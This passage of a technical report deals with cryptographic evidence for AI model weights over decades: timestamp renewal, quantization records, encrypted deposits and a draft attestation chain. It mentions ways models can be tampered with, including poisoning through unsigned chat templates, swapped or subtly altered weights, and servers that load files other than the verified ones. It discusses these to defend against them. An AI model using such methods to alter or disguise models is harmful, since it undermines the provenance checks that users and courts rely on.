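Suppose that in 2050 the archive makes a 4-bit version of the example model. The original's evidence includes the token T₁ from 2026 and T₂ from 2036, and SHA3-512 is still secure. The archive would:

1. check the original files against their evidence record;
2. convert them on two different kinds of machine, with the rounding shortcut off, and confirm that the results are identical;
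3. write a conversion record with the digests of the original and converted files, all the inputs in Liu and Tsai's manifest, and the result of the check in step 1;
4. sign this record with its own SLH-DSA key;
5. get a timestamp over the converted files, the signed record, the importance matrix and the software.

In 2055, the archive puts T₂ and the 2050 token into one hash tree, so the token T₃ renews the evidence for both versions. Later renewals also cover both, so at the next hash-tree renewal the archive will have to read about 2.6 TB instead of 2 TB.

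A verifier in 2076 who has everything needed can check the developer's signature on the original weights, repeat the conversion and compare the result with the archive's converted copy. For the conversion itself, the verifier then has to trust the archive only on its choice of settings and calibration data.

If the original weights are lost, the verifier can still prove that the developer signed a certain list of digests, because the archive has kept the 2026 manifest and signature, which are small files. The conversion record lists the same original files, and the timestamps show that neither the record nor the converted weights have changed since 2050. But nobody can check that the converted weights came from those files. A dishonest archive could have quantized a different model in 2050 and put the genuine digests in its record.

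| What survives until 2076 | What the verifier has to take on trust |
|---|---|
| The original, the converted files and the record | Nothing about whether the archive followed the recorded steps |
| The converted files and the record | The archive's statement that it converted the original |
| The same, with matching reports from two other institutions | That at least one of the three was honest |
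| The converted files and their timestamp only | Any connection to the developer |

The verifier can't reconstruct the original weights from the converted file, because a 4-bit code has only 16 possible values and a 16-bit weight has 65,536. Many different originals would give the same file. The institutions that hold parallel copies should therefore each make the conversion in 2050 and publish their digests while the original still exists. Later conversions should also start from the original. If the archive converts the 2050 version again in 2100, the verifier must trust two conversions, and the rounding errors add up.

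Lost original weights may be found later. While SHA3-512 is secure, a verifier can recognise them from their digests. But under the rules of Gondrom and colleagues, a hash-tree renewal covers only files that are still present, so the archive can't move the missing weights to a new hash function. If they are found after SHA3-512 has failed, a verifier will no longer be able to identify them.

### Dating weights without showing them

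A developer can collect evidence for a model it never releases, since the timestamping authority receives only a digest. If the developer gives a court access to the model in 2076, an expert can hash the files in a locked room and compare the result with the evidence.

Anyone with a leaked copy of the weights can use a published digest to confirm that the copy is genuine. Someone could also guess the contents of a short configuration file and test each guess against the file's digest. The developer can prevent both by keeping the manifest private and timestamping one digest computed from both the manifest and 32 random bytes. It then has to preserve those bytes as carefully as the weights, because without them nobody can connect the model to its timestamp.

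Hash-tree renewal is the harder problem because only someone with access to the weights can do it. If the developer keeps the only copy and closes in 2035, nobody can carry out the renewal due in 2036.

If the developer hashed different weights at a renewal, the public would not learn of the mismatch with the old digests until someone inspected the weights. In principle, the developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that one hidden file has both the old digest and the new one. For a 2 TB file, the proof would have to cover about 31 billion steps of SHA-256 alone, and someone with access to the weights would still have to make it.

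### Encrypted copies

Depositing an encrypted copy with an archive solves part of this problem. The archive can rehash the encrypted files without the key, so renewal no longer depends on the developer. However, Gondrom and colleagues warn that proof about encrypted data does not always extend to the unencrypted contents.

Suppose the encrypted data is 1011, and decryption flips each bit where the key has a 1. The key 0110 gives 1101, while the key 0001 gives 1010. Someone who can choose the key afterwards can therefore produce any content they like, and the timestamp on 1011 remains valid whichever key they choose. Gondrom and colleagues therefore require a method that ties the encrypted data to one original, and they recommend archiving the evidence needed to prove the connection. For the example model, the developer could add an unencrypted note with the name of a standard cipher that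 uses a 256-bit key and a digest of the key. If the key is random, the digest does not help anyone guess it.

The evidence also covers the exact bits of the encrypted files, so if the cipher weakens in 2060 and the archive re-encrypts the weights, the new files won't match it. Gondrom and colleagues suggest that a notary could re-encrypt the weights and vouch for the change, much as the archive vouches for its conversion in 2050. Encrypting the old encrypted files a second time with a stronger cipher would be simpler. Removing the outer layer gives back exactly the bits that the evidence covers, and the archive can add that layer without knowing the developer's key. Neither method protects copies stolen earlier.

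A developer may prefer to keep the unencrypted weights and delete the encrypted ones. To use the evidence, it must then encrypt the weights again and get the same bits, which requires the original key, cipher and any random values. RFC 4998 has an optional field for this information. The developer should fill in this field itself so that the archive never receives the key.

If the cipher is broken, the weights are exposed, but the proof remains valid because the timestamps depend on hash functions and signatures. Losing the decryption key also leaves the proof intact, but nobody can then read the weights. Splitting this key among several holders would guard against its loss without letting any single holder decrypt the model, although splitting a signing key adds little.

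### Files that the signature leaves out

Publishers often don't sign a model's configuration files or its chat template, which formats the conversation. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* concludes that signing the complete release closes this gap.

An archive should look for such gaps before it makes the first evidence record. If the developer's manifest omits the chat template, the archive can add the template to the data group. The timestamp will then show that this version existed in 2026, but not that the developer wrote it. Only a developer that still exists can confirm that, by signing a complete manifest.

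Conversion can hide where parts of a model came from, because a GGUF file holds the tokenizer, the chat template and the weights together. One digest then covers the whole file, but the tokenizer and template may have come from the converter rather than the developer. The conversion record should therefore list them separately with their sources.

### A draft that links training data to answers

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records that follows a model from its training data to each answer it gives. The document is an Internet-Draft by one person, not a standard. The first version is dated March 31, 2026, and a second followed on August 26. In the first version, the chain has five kinds of record, each including a digest of an earlier one.

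| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Training data | The root of a hash tree over all the documents |
| Weights | A digest of the model's tensors |
| Quantization, if any | Digests of the source, the result and the conversion program, with the rounding error in each layer |
| Deployment | The digest of the weights and the public key of the server that runs them |
| Answer | Digests of the question, the answer and the weights, with the time |

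This could help a court identify which version of a model made a decision in 2030. The court would trace the signature on the answer to the server's key, and then to the weights. Hashing tensors instead of files could also keep the digest the same when the file format changes, although the draft doesn't define the order in which to hash them.

The design is weak for long-term use. Every signature uses ECDSA P-256, so anyone who breaks that scheme could rewrite the whole chain, from the training data to the answers. Sharif leaves post-quantum signatures to a future revision. The servers' keys should change at least once a month, and the provider removes an old key from its public list after a recommended 30 days, keeping it only in its own archive. If a key leaks, verifiers must reject everything signed with it, including genuine answers from before the leak. An outside archive could avoid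 most of these problems by collecting and timestamping the keys and records soon after they are created. It could timestamp a day's answers together using a single hash tree.

The quantization record also has gaps. Liu and Tsai point out that it doesn't have to include the importance matrix, and that someone on a different machine can't use a digest of the conversion program to work out how to build an equivalent program. A targeted alteration can also stay within the draft's limits on rounding error.

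### Genuine weights may be unsafe, or not in use

Even an unbroken chain shows only where the bits came from. A developer can train a dangerous model, sign it properly and pass it to an honest archive, and every check in 2076 will succeed. CoSAI allows for signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a particular test. A timestamped safety report from 2026 would show later readers what the developer claimed at the time. Preserving the weights is more useful, because researchers in 2076 could repeat the tests on the genuine model and add better ones.

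The chain also doesn't show which model a server is running. An operator can verify the genuine files and then load others. CoSAI advises checking the files immediately before loading them, and Gan and Ghodsi go further by hashing the weights on the graphics processor as they arrive in its memory. Both methods protect an honest operator from tampered files, but a customer who suspects the operator and sees only the model's answers can't use them to check which model is running.

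Sharif's deployment record addresses this with a statement signed by the server's hardware. The customer has to trust the chip's maker, and the statement needs timestamps and renewal like any other signature. For a decision made in 2030, an archive would have to save that evidence at the time, because by 2076 nobody could query the chip.
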